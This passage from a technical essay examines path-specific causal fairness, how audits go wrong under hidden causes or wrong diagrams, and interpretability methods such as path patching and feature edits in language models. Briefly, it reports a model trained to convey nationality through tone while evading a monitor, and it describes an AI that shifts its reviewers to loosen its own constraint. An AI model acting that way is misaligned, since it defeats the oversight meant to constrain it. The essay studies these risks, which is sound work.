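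Wu and colleagues do the same for whole diagrams. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of types. The observed frequencies are sums of these probabilities, and so is the path-specific effect, apart from a known scaling factor. Linear programming, which optimises a sum under constraints that are also sums, finds the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. No method can give a narrower range without further assumptions. If the whole range lies within the tolerance τ, the predictor is fair. If the whole range lies beyond the tolerance on one side, the predictor is unfair. Otherwise, the data are not enough to tell whether it is fair.

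They tested the method on simulated data with a hidden common cause, for four groups of people. The true effects lay between −0.09 and 0.15, but every range was 1 wide, such as −0.45 to 0.55, because the data put no limit on the counterfactual half of the comparison, which could be any probability from 0 to 1. In a second simulation, with a recanting witness but no hidden cause, the range for the whole population was only 0.177 to 0.184. They also used the Adult data to compare the method with one that assumes no hidden causes. With a tolerance of 0.1, the ranges there show unfairness in four of the eight groups and fairness in one, and leave the other three undecided.

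The number of types also grows fast. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause has four types, but with four such causes it has 65,536. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need this treatment. Even so, an auditor could not list the types for a free-text log without first reducing the text to a few categories.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* replaces the linear programme with random sampling. It draws thousands of causal models that include hidden causes and fit the data, then reports the range containing the middle 95% of their effects. For the COMPAS risk scores, it estimates how being over 30 instead of under 30 changes the probability of a high score. The effect along the direct route lies between −0.004 and 0.098, and the effect through prior offences lies between 0.051 and 0.243. The second range excludes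 zero, which shows that the route is active. For sex, the indirect effect lies between −0.058 and 0.174, a range that includes zero, so even its sign is unknown. Cutting off the extreme 5% is questionable for a safety rule, because models at the ends of the range fit the data as well as those in the middle, and which models count as extreme depends on the assumptions built into the sampling. The paper also suggests taking the smallest and largest sampled effects as an approximate worst case, which seems more appropriate here.

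Ranges can be wide even without hidden common causes. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of individuals whom a treatment makes worse off along each route, assuming no unmeasured confounding. In a trial that offered housing vouchers to poor American families, the vouchers worsened the mental health of between 32% and 46% of adults through routes other than neighbourhood poverty, although their average effect was good. For the route through neighbourhood poverty, the range was 4% to 94%. As in the AZT example, nobody can observe the same person under both treatments, and hidden common causes would widen the range further.

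### Acting on an undecided range

Suppose the developers tolerate an effect of 0.1 along the forbidden pathway and the range is −0.3 to 0.7. They can't use the middle of the range, 0.2, as an estimate, because it is no more likely than any other value. They also shouldn't pass the AI because the range includes zero, since they banned the pathway because they suspect that the AI uses the log. For a safety rule, an undecided result should count as a failure until somebody narrows the range. The developers are usually in the best position to narrow it, since they can swap logs, assign panels at random, or record the history of station building so that it is no longer hidden.

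If they can do none of these things, a rule that must hold in the worst case comes close to banning the whole log. Suppose they know that a log showing showpiece approvals adds g stations to the design compared with one that doesn't, but a hidden cause may link the panel's taste to the log. The effect of taste through the log is

g × [P(L = 1 | do(R = 1)) − P(L = 1 | do(R = 0))].

If the developers have only records of panels and logs, the range for the expression in brackets is exactly 1 wide and always includes zero, by the same arithmetic as in the table of project types. One end must therefore be at least 0.5 away from zero, so the worst-case effect is at least g/2. For an AI that follows D = 2B + 3L, that is at least 1.5 stations. To guarantee an effect of no more than 0.1 stations, the developers would have to keep g below 0.2, so the AI could hardly use the approvals at all. The same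 limit applies to any other entry that taste might affect, including the engineering faults, because the records can't rule out such an effect. The AI could still follow the brief, so the rule would exclude the log but not the reviewers' taste altogether.

A limit on the hidden cause, such as Γ, would let the AI use more of the log, but the limit becomes part of the specification, along with the baseline and the treatment of interactions. Randomly assigning panels is better where possible, because it reduces the expression in brackets to a single number that the developers can estimate, and it shows them which kinds of entry depend on taste on average. But developers cannot reassign the people who wrote an AI's training data, so for habits the AI learned from that data, they would have to choose a value of Γ that they cannot check.

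## What if the causal diagram is wrong?

Sensitivity analysis and ranges help with hidden common causes, but they rely on the drawn arrows being correct. The developers can leave out an arrow or draw it backwards. They can also assume the wrong function for a variable or treat several different things as one variable.

### Missing and reversed arrows

Suppose the AI also reads the minutes of project meetings, M, in which reviewers mention stations they admire. The developers forgot about the minutes, so their diagram lacks the route R → M → D. Let D = 2B + 3L + 2M, and let all three documents favour showpieces. The AI then designs seven showpiece stations, or four when the developers block the log. They attribute all four to the brief, although two come from the minutes.

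Records can sometimes reveal such a gap. If the diagram is right, the panel's taste makes no difference among projects with the same brief and log. If taste does make a difference, the diagram is missing something, though the records don't show what. This check can't be done when every brief matches its panel's taste, because panels with different tastes then never issue the same brief.

The rule's wording also determines whether it covers routes missing from the diagram. "Taste may influence the design only through the brief" forbids the route through the minutes, even though nobody drew that route. But the developers can't swap the minutes if they have forgotten about them.

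A reversed arrow may leave no trace in the records at all. Suppose the developers know that the brief and the log are connected, but not how. Perhaps the office files each brief in the log, or perhaps reviewers consult the log before they write the brief. Let B and L measure how strongly each document favours showpieces, and let D = 2B + 3L. Here are two models:

- **Brief → log:** B = R + ε_B and L = 0.5R + 0.5B + ε_L
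- **Log → brief:** L = R + ε_L and B = 0.5R + 0.5L + ε_B

The background factors ε are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for the document that comes first and 0.75 for the other. Both models then produce exactly the same records, and in both a taste for showpieces adds five stations, but by different routes.

| Stations added by taste | Brief → log | Log → brief |
|---|---|---|
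| Through the brief only | 2 | 1 |
| Through the log only | 1.5 | 3 |
| Through both documents | 1.5 | 1 |

A rule against every route through the log forbids three stations in the first model and four in the second. The route through both the log and the brief also means something different in each model. In the first, the AI learns the reviewers' wishes from a copy of the brief in the log. In the second, the reviewers look at the log before stating their wishes in the brief, and it is hard to see why that should stop the AI from following the brief.

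The developers could settle the arrow's direction by checking the dates on the files. They could also avoid the question with a rule about how the AI uses each file. If they keep the brief and swap the log, the design changes by three stations per unit of L in both models. Such a rule depends mainly on the arrows that lead into the AI, which the developers can test, and much less on arrows further back.

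The arrow might also run from the log to taste, if the city appoints reviewers whose opinions match its past decisions. Taste then has no effect on the log, so the forbidden effect is zero no matter how closely the AI copies the log. In fairness research, mistaking a common cause for a mediator, or the reverse, has produced some of the largest changes in verdict.

### How much the verdicts change

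Researchers who don't know the diagram can try to infer it from data with causal discovery algorithms such as PC, FCI and GES. PC and FCI test which variables become independent once others are known, and FCI also allows for hidden common causes. GES searches for the diagram that best balances fit against complexity. All three may be unable to determine the direction of some arrows.

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) compared estimates from such diagrams of how race affects violent reoffending in the Broward County records. They counted influence through age or sex as discrimination and influence through prior offences as legitimate. In one diagram compatible with PC's output, race affects age, and the estimated discrimination through age and sex is 9.6 percentage points against non-white defendants. When they reversed that arrow, the estimate became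 6.4 points in favour of non-white defendants. Neither direction makes causal sense, because a person's race and age don't affect each other. The two probably correlate because of who ends up in court records, so a correct diagram might contain neither arrow. PC and FCI also drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending, but GES did not.

The same algorithm can even give different answers on the same dataset. On the Adult census data, Binkytė and colleagues found no direct arrow from sex to income with either PC or GES. *Causal Humility*, which uses more variables, reports that arrow with both. In that paper, GES found no route from race to income, while FCI left every route from race, sex and age unresolved.

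Analysts who assign the roles by hand can be just as wrong. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, analysed the Adult data twice. In the first analysis, they treated education as a common cause of gender and income, and working hours as a mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender accounted for about 16 of those points. In the second, they treated native country and "relationship", a person's role in the household, as the common causes, and added occupation as a mediator. The total effect of gender fell to 0.5 points out of a gap of 17.4, and they concluded that there was no substantial discrimination. But "relationship" includes the values "husband" and "wife". A variable that largely records people's gender can't be a cause of it, and adjusting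 for it removes most of the difference they set out to explain.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, by Nagesh and colleagues, compares an expert's causal diagram for 299 heart-failure patients with one inferred by the FCI algorithm. Switching from the expert's diagram to FCI's changed the direct effect of gender on death from −6.9 to +3.2 percentage points, and the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0. But the standard deviations under the expert's diagram exceeded 39 points, so the changes of sign are weak evidence that the effects differ. The disagreement about structure is clearer, since the best of four algorithms recovered only 10 of the expert's 27 connections. In FCI's diagram, every mediator except ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) became a common cause. The expert's diagram is also an unreliable standard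 because it contains cycles.

With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams, so nobody can check them all. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes resampling the data many times, running a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, and reporting the range of fairness verdicts across the resulting diagrams. In a simulation with a protected attribute and two features, changing the attribute made an average of 59.5% of unfavourable predictions favourable, with a range of 50% to 71%, when the algorithm was told only that the attribute came before the features. When the arrow from the attribute to the first feature was ruled out, the average for the same classifier was 0.3%, with a range of 0% to 4.8%. A narrow range therefore shows only that the candidate diagrams agree, and if an auditor wrongly rules out an arrow,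 a classifier can appear fair with little apparent uncertainty.

On the Adult data, the audit suggested no discrimination when it assumed no causal order among the variables, but the uncertainty was wide. When it assumed that sex, race, age and native country come before the other variables, it indicated discrimination against women with high confidence. That order is reasonable here, but the result depended heavily on it.

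*Causal Humility* proposes a way for institutions to handle such disagreement. Analysts should disclose the assumptions that could change a verdict, leave room for rival diagrams, accept "unresolved" as a result, and keep any action in proportion to the evidence. They would record all this on a "causal card" attached to the verdict, which would help prevent readers from taking "this algorithm found no route from race to income" to mean "race does not affect income". The paper does not test the cards on real auditors. It also offers no general rule for deciding which rival diagrams deserve attention, so someone still has to notice errors such as a diagram in which race causes age.

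### The wrong function

Developers can draw every arrow correctly and still remove the wrong amount of influence. Suppose the AI follows D = 2B + 3L + 4BL, where D is the number of showpiece stations above or below the average for a city of that size. The developers, however, assume that the effects of the brief (B) and the log (L) simply add up. If the records contain each combination of brief and log equally often, the best additive model gives the log an effect of 5, the average of 3 with a plain brief and 7 with a showpiece brief. The developers therefore subtract 5 from every design with a showpiece log.

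| | Plain log | Showpiece log, uncorrected | Showpiece log, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain brief | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Showpiece brief | 2 | 9 | 4 |

The log's average effect is now zero, so an audit that assumes additivity would pass the AI. But swapping the log still changes every design by two stations, down if the brief is plain and up if it is for showpieces.

The developers can discover this by running the AI on all four combinations, but they have no such test for the functions that describe people. Valério and colleagues imagine a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In their equation, being local adds 0.2 to a person's income, so Bob, a local with an income of 0.9, would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant. If being local instead multiplied income by 1.4, he would have earned 0.64. Both equations fit average incomes of 0.7 for locals and 0.5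 for immigrants. The spread of incomes in each group might help the developers choose between them, but no record shows what Bob would have earned as an immigrant.

A wrong assumption about functions can also produce wrong arrows. The discovery algorithm LiNGAM directs every arrow by assuming that all functions are linear and that the background factors do not follow normal distributions. Binkytė and colleagues tested it on 100,000 simulated cases from a known diagram with six variables. It recovered the diagram when the background factors were uniformly distributed. When they were normally distributed, it still directed every arrow but got the diagram wrong. PC, FCI and GES, which make no such assumption, correctly directed four of the seven arrows and left the direction of the other three open.

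### What does it mean to change someone's taste?

Suppose the panels with R = 1 consist mostly of architects, who like grand halls and want to please the mayor. Setting R = 0 could mean that engineers replace them, or that the same architects stop liking grand halls. Suppose also that the architects approved three more showpieces than engineers would have, and that they would have approved two of those three to please the mayor even if they hadn't liked grand halls. If each approval in the log adds one station to the design, the effect of taste through the log is three stations under the first interpretation and one under the second. The diagram is the same for both because "taste" covers both the liking for grand halls and the wish to please the mayor.

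In fairness research, a version of this problem has become an objection to the whole approach. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that causal diagrams treat sex as a modular cause, one we could change while leaving the rest of the system intact. In their view, sex and race consist of social relations and meanings. Part of being Black in the United States is then having a certain position in society, so being Black isn't a separate trait that causes disadvantage. An arrow from race to that position would be a mistake, much like an arrow from being a bachelor to being unmarried. If that is right, asking how an employer would have treated the same person with a different race and everything else equal is conceptually mistaken, not just impractical, because too much of "everything else" is part of race.

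Path-specific methods seem to avoid this by letting a change of race alter a person's whole history, except along the permitted routes. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu replies with the case of Jamal, a Black student at a mostly Black high school with a grade average of 3.7. To decide whether an employer treated him fairly, we must compare him with a white counterpart, Greg. Greg might attend the same school with the same 3.7. He might have 3.9, if we adjust for the gap between Black and white students at that school. Or he might attend the mostly white school nearby and have 3.82, if we adjust for the national gap. Both gaps are real, and no causal fact determines which, if either, we should adjust for. Hu concludes that we judge outcomes first and then arrange the diagram to match. The method then adds nothing to our judgement, because we relabel the routes whenever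 its result differs.

One reply is to choose a narrower variable, as a commenter suggested on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML ...* (2023), which discusses Hu's argument. In a well-known 2004 experiment, economists sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The commenter argued that because employers could infer race only from the name, the name is the race for this purpose. Changing a name is a clearly defined intervention.

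Another commenter gave the example of an employer who bans afros for everyone. The ban discriminates by race only if hairstyle counts as part of race rather than as part of "everything else". An analyst who holds more features equal will therefore find less discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann seem right that a diagram can't settle which features belong to race. The narrower variable makes the question answerable, but somebody has to argue that it is still the question that matters, and in discrimination cases that argument is often the whole dispute. The transit developers have a similar problem, because a liking for showpieces may consist partly in a readiness to approve them, in which case the verdicts in the log are not simply effects of taste. But they can avoid it by leaving out the variable "taste" and requiring that the design stay the same when they edit the approvals in the log,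 which is an intervention they can carry out. That rule covers less, since it doesn't apply to the minutes or to any other document that reflects the same taste.

### Obeying several diagrams at once

Developers who can't choose between diagrams could require the AI to obey the rule under all of them. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) explains why obeying it exactly under every diagram is usually unworkable. Each diagram gives a person a different counterpart, and each counterpart adds a constraint. With enough diagrams, only a predictor that gives everybody the same answer satisfies every constraint.

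In the transit case, obeying the rules from just two possible diagrams would force the AI to ignore the brief as well as the log. Under the first diagram, the office files the brief in the log, and the rule requires the same design whenever only the log changes. Under the second, reviewers copy the log's preference into the brief, so a different log would have led to a different brief. A rule against every route through the log then requires the same design when the brief and log are both for a showpiece as when both are for a plain design. An AI that obeys both rules must therefore produce one design for all four combinations of brief and log.

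Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε. For each person and each candidate model j, let gap_j be the difference between the prediction for that person and the prediction for their counterpart in model j. Training minimises

average prediction error + λ × Σ_j average of max(0, gap_j − ε),

where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. They choose the smallest λ at which at least 95% of people satisfy the limit in every model. Where a model leaves the counterpart uncertain, the gap must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They tried this on law school grades and on reoffending in Broward County, with two candidate models for each. In the second test, their predictors clearly beat a constant prediction even under strict settings. The transit AI would gain little from the tolerance, because an AI that simply follows D = 2B needs an ε of at least 2.

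They also considered weighting the candidate models by probability and averaging the predictors that are fair under each. They rejected this because the averaged prediction could be unfair to somebody under one or even all of the models.

One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models and does not explain where to get one. Later methods derive the candidates from data. The method in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) identifies features that the protected attribute does not affect and predicts from those alone. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) penalises unfairness instead, but assumes that the data determine the direction of every arrow to or from the protected attribute.

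*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) drops that assumption and groups the variables into clusters, which leaves fewer arrows to infer. The method then penalises the worst unfairness among the diagrams that remain possible. On the German loan data, it reduced measured unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065 with almost no loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, it reduced unfairness from 0.030 to 0.014, but two earlier methods reached 0.015, and results varied between runs by much more than that 0.001 gap. The method also considers only diagrams without hidden common causes, and Chikahara had to rely on diagrams from earlier papers to measure fairness on real data.

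### When the system learns

A college admissions process does not react to an arrow accidentally left out of its diagram, but a learning system may, because training rewards it for using any path that works. In the MONA loan experiment, ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone without the monitor catching it. This shows the problem in one model, on a task that researchers designed to encourage this behavior.

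The more general claim, that training tends to push influence onto routes missing from the diagram, rests mostly on argument so far. If developers penalise the AI for using the log but keep rewarding approval, the minutes become its easiest remaining source of information about the reviewers. The AI may have barely used them before, and the 2M in its equation could become 5M. Training produces the arrows into the design, so a diagram that developers checked before a training run may not describe the AI afterwards. They would have to repeat their tests after each run, including tests of the network's internals if those prove reliable.

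The AI's behaviour can also change the data behind the diagram. Once the AI is in use, the log accumulates verdicts on the AI's own designs, which adds an arrow from the design to the log. Since a causal diagram can't contain cycles, the developers have to draw each year's log and design separately, with this year's design affecting next year's log.

The AI can then change the log that serves as its baseline. In the earlier calculation, 20% of the logs from plain-service panels showed approvals of showpieces, and an AI that combined such a log with a showpiece panel's brief designed 2.84 showpiece stations on average. If the AI's attractive presentations win over some plain-service reviewers and the share rises to 60%, the same formula gives 5.32 stations. The AI has followed the rule throughout, but its influence on the reviewers has nearly doubled the number of showpieces the rule permits.

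The recommender simulations demonstrated this kind of feedback for artificial users, and it is a plausible guess that it also happens with panels of human reviewers. The developers could guard against it by building the baseline only from logs that predate the AI, but those logs would lack every engineering fault the city has discovered since.

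## Can a pathway be blocked in a trained language model?

If the transit AI is a language model, its developers can study two graphs. One is the causal diagram, which describes how taste shapes the brief and the log in the world, and represents the whole AI as a single function that turns those documents into a design. The other is the computational graph of the network inside the AI, where the nodes are calculations and the arrows are the numbers that pass from one to the next.

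Developers know every function in the network's computational graph and can rerun any part of it with altered inputs. With only a few extra runs, they can compute a nested counterfactual that no experiment on people could produce. Even a recanting witness doesn't prevent this, because a program can send different values of the same variable to different parts of the network.

But this graph begins with the text the AI reads, so it doesn't include the reviewers. The developers still need the causal diagram to work out what log other reviewers would have left. They also have to find out what information each internal route carries, since the same part of the network may handle both the approvals and the engineering faults. If the AI absorbed the log during training, the log has shaped the functions themselves instead of entering as an input, so there may be no single arrow to cut.

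### Following one route through a network

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied the theory of direct and indirect effects to the inside of a language model. Earlier methods could show that a network held some information, but not that the network used it. In an example from a preliminary version, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a model continues the prompt "The nurse said that", and the probabilities it gives to "she" and "he" measure its bias. The researchers then changed "nurse" to "man". To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they could keep "nurse" in the prompt but set that neuron to the value it has when the prompt says "man". According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

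This method treats a neuron or other component as the mediator. To isolate a route between two components, researchers use path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They concentrated on its attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. For each sentence they wrote a twin with three unrelated names. To measure the influence of one head on a later one, they proceeded roughly as follows:

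1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the first head its output from the twin. Hold the other heads at their original outputs, and record what the later head now receives.
3. Run the original sentence once more with that altered input to the later head. Let everything after it respond, and measure how far Mary's lead over John shrinks.

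They worked backwards from the answer and identified 26 heads that together do most of the task. Three of these, the "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to what it received:

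- A = f₀(x) + x
- output = f₁(A) + A

Four routes lead from the input to the output, because the signal can pass through or bypass each layer. Giving each route its own copy of the input turns the network into

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

When all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. Researchers measure one route by changing only its copy. For example, let x be 0 for a plain-service log and 1 for a showpiece log, and let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a² be two made-up functions.

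| Copies of the input set to 1 | Route | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| x₀ | Bypasses both layers | 1 |
| x₁ | First layer only | 2 |
| x₂ | Second layer only | 1 |
| x₃ | First layer, then second | 4 |
| All four | | 12 |

In the row for x₃, the first layer's output is 2 as input to the second layer and 0 as direct input to the final sum. This makes the first layer a recanting witness, but the effect is still exactly 4. The separate effects add up to 8 rather than 12 because the second layer squares the sum of two routes, and the interaction between them contributes the other 4. So the developers still have to decide how the rule treats interactions.

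Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. They use it to test claims about which routes matter. They feed a different input to every route that is unimportant according to the claim and check whether the output changes. In one test, they examined a simple mechanism that other researchers had proposed for how a small two-layer model continues repeated phrases. The routes in that mechanism accounted for 28.2% of the behaviour, and adding some plausible extra routes raised this to 48.6%.

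These percentages are averages over a chosen set of texts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that a claim can do well on average and fail badly on a few inputs, and they suggest measuring the worst case when rare failures matter. Rare failures do matter for a ban on using the log. *APP* (2025), which describes path patching as one of the most widely used ways to find circuits, warns that automated searches for these routes can be noisy and can miss components that work against the right answer.

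### An internal edit and its control

Suppose the developers edit the network where they think the log's influence travels, and the AI then designs fewer showpieces. The edit may have blocked the intended pathway or only disrupted the network. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in edits meant to stop models from revealing personal data.

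They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They then trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent a model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The hope is that some feature corresponds to patients' names, for example, and that suppressing it will stop the model from revealing them.

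Lee and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. For each, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct personal data. They then subtracted double that feature's contribution from the model's activity. As a control, they made a change of the same size at the same positions in the text, but in a random direction. A second control used the direction of another feature, chosen at random from the same dictionary.

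Seventeen of the 36 edits succeeded when judged only by the fall in probability. Lee and colleagues also required that the correct data drop in the model's ranking of possible continuations, and that the edit have at least five times the effect of the random edit on both measures. Only one edit passed, and three passed when the factor was lowered to two.

In the middle tested layer of Gemma-2-9B, random directions reduced or altered the probability more than the chosen feature did for all four types of data. For names, each of 20 other dictionary features suppressed the data more strongly than the chosen one. In three of the nine combinations of model and layer, the procedure chose the same feature for names, ID numbers, phone numbers and email addresses.

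The one successful edit shows that the test can be passed. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the feature chosen for names had almost 2,000 times the effect of a random direction, and editing it changed accuracy on three benchmarks, two of them medical, by at most one point. Two of the failed edits lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points.

Lee and colleagues also ran a mediation study of 9,000 runs. They chose candidate features by how often they were active just before the personal data. They then compared notes containing the original data with notes containing substitutes, and measured how much of the difference remained when they switched a feature off. Of the 150 candidates in cases with a measurable difference, 146 gave results within a factor of two of those for a random direction. This criterion is coarse because a feature that carried a third of the effect would still count as indistinguishable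 from random.

The study covers only single features in fairly small models, so editing several features or a whole circuit may work better. Its results still give the transit developers good reason to compare any internal edit with a random edit of the same size. Without that comparison, a fall in the number of showpieces is weak evidence that the edit blocked the log's pathway.

### Routes that take over

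Suppose two parts of a network each carry information about the reviewers' taste, and either part alone is enough to influence the design. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so an auditor who tests the parts one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2. When they disabled all the name movers at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

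Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of a single component in the intact network. Their method removes the main components first, then looks for components whose removal now matters more. In GPT-2, it ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. In eight other models, adding the heads it found gave a more complete account of the behaviour than adding the same number of random heads.

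Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on. They argue that the apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time and oppose it less when its signal weakens. Removing a component entirely can't distinguish the two explanations, so they varied its signal gradually. Let λ be 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. They found that another component's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

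E(λ) = own + γλ.

For example, if own = 1 and γ = −3, the component subtracts 2 from the support for the answer in the normal network and adds 1 when the signal is gone. It seems to compensate for the lost signal, although its rule has not changed. To measure each contribution, Ahmad and colleagues used a nested counterfactual, in which they gave the component the value it would have had on the opposite prompt in the same altered network.

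In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 components responded to the main signal in this way, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2's name task were also counterweights. The disagreement matters to an auditor because a counterweight has a measurable effect in the intact network, while a dormant backup does not. Both explanations could be right about different components, since three of the ten heads did not follow this pattern and methods restricted to the intact network were poor at finding GPT-2's backups.

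Larger models may compensate less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled heads in six models from one family until each model had lost the same amount of direct support for the right name, 0.5 on the model's internal scale. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, compensated for only about a quarter of it. They found the same trend in a second family, but all these results come from one grammatical task and from models much smaller than today's leading systems.

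The transit developers therefore can't use measurements from before an edit to certify the network after it, because a backup route may have had no effect until they cut the main one. After the cut, they need to swap the log again, with both kinds of brief, and see whether the design still changes.

### Choosing the facts outside the model

Developers can also leave the network alone and control its inputs and outputs. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) do this in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*. In their main example, an analyst wants fictional job applicants for testing an employment service. She supplies each applicant's sex and age, and a language model is supposed to fill in education, employment and salary. She wants sex to influence employment and salary only by way of education. The method has five steps:

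1. A language model lists the variables in the request and notes which ones already have values.
2. A statistical model learns how those variables are distributed in real data, such as a census survey.
3. The system takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The analyst chooses which effects to remove and which routes to permit. The system adjusts the data in causal order, keeping each person's rank. A woman whose salary is high for women like her, for example, gets a salary that is equally high for comparable men.
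5. The system draws a record from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story that contains those values. It then checks the story and asks again if a value is wrong.

Okanović and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where the analyst removes every causal effect of sex. Let x be the applicant's sex, x₀ the baseline sex, z her age and y the rest of her record. Then

P_adjusted(y | x, z) = P_real(y | x₀, z).

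With men as the baseline, a 40-year-old woman's record has the same distribution as a 40-year-old man's. If the analyst instead supplies the record and asks for the applicant's sex, the answer depends only on age.

The guarantee covers only the adjusted population, not the finished story. It requires representative data, a correct diagram and no hidden common causes among education, employment and salary. The person making the request can also reintroduce the effect, for instance by supplying a real woman's education, which already reflects the influence of sex.

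Permitting only some routes creates a further difficulty. Suppose the analyst permits every route through employment but not the route from sex through education straight to salary. Education is then a recanting witness, because it affects salary by both a permitted route and a forbidden one. Okanović and colleagues avoid this problem if the analyst also permits every variable that sex affects and that comes before a permitted variable. Otherwise they have to assume that people keep their ranks, which no one can confirm from the data.

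"Specifying What an AI May Not Know Using Path-Specific Causal Effects" tested the method with four models of 4 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on three American surveys and one simulated population. One of these models, given a separate prompt, extracted the attributes from the stories. Removing all effects reduced the average gap between groups in the final outcomes, such as salary or diabetes, from 6.56 to 0.54 percentage points. The four models gave very similar results, as expected when the values come from outside the model.

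The results with a permitted route are harder to interpret. In the simulated population, the researchers permitted the routes through education and removed the other indirect effects on salary. The indirect effect rose from 6.96 points before the removal to 7.26 after it. All the indirect routes in the simulation push salaries in the same direction, so removing the one that bypasses education should have lowered the effect. Okanović and colleagues consider the result consistent with the exemption for education, but they did not measure the permitted and forbidden parts separately.

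The method also controls only the attributes on its list. In one sample story, the system chose Martha's sex, age bracket, education, part-time status and salary, but the language model added that she enjoys gardening and works as a library assistant. One story isn't enough to establish bias, but Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes may remain. In the MONA loan experiment, tone alone conveyed an applicant's nationality, and a check that extracts only listed attributes would miss this.

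The analyst also has to judge the proposed diagram. The researchers asked five models to assign causal roles to the variables in 12 test cases, presenting each case five times. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference diagram in 51 of 60 attempts, and the best of the other four models matched it in 36. In one case, Astra always put type of employer before working hours, while the reference reversed the order. Both orders are plausible, but they give different pathways to permit or forbid.

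This approach suits tasks in which a few attributes determine what matters and their values can be drawn from a population. It takes the choice of those values away from the language model, so it does not block a pathway inside the model. In the transit project, the developers wanted the AI to do the designing, but this approach would require them to draw the number of showpiece stations from a statistical model of past designs and leave the AI to write the description.

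### Measuring the routes from outside

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) measure path-specific effects in language models that score résumés, but they do not try to remove these effects. They separate two indirect paths from gender or race to the score. One runs through qualifications, represented by education and years of experience, and may count as business necessity. The other runs through proxies, represented by name and address.

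Real résumés seldom state gender or race, and changing only the name on a résumé breaks the usual links between attributes. Yu and colleagues instead built 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that names, education, experience and place of residence vary together roughly as they do among real workers. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into text, and the models then scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

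Because the two indirect routes may interact, Yu and colleagues measure each one twice and take the average. Let S(q, p) be the average score when the direct route transmits "male", the qualifications respond to gender q and the proxies respond to gender p. The effect through qualifications is

½ {[S(male, female) − S(female, female)] + [S(male, male) − S(female, male)]}.

In the transit example with nine showpiece stations, this convention attributes four stations to the brief and five to the log, splitting the interaction evenly. The effects then add up to nine, but the convention would be a poor choice for a ban because two of the stations it attributes to the brief, the permitted route, would not exist without the log.

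Yu and colleagues tested four language models and four models that also read images. Each combination of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute (gender or race) counts as one case.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that largely cancelled out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
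| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

In the six cases of cancellation, an auditor who looked only at the total effect would have found nothing wrong. Adding a synthetic photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

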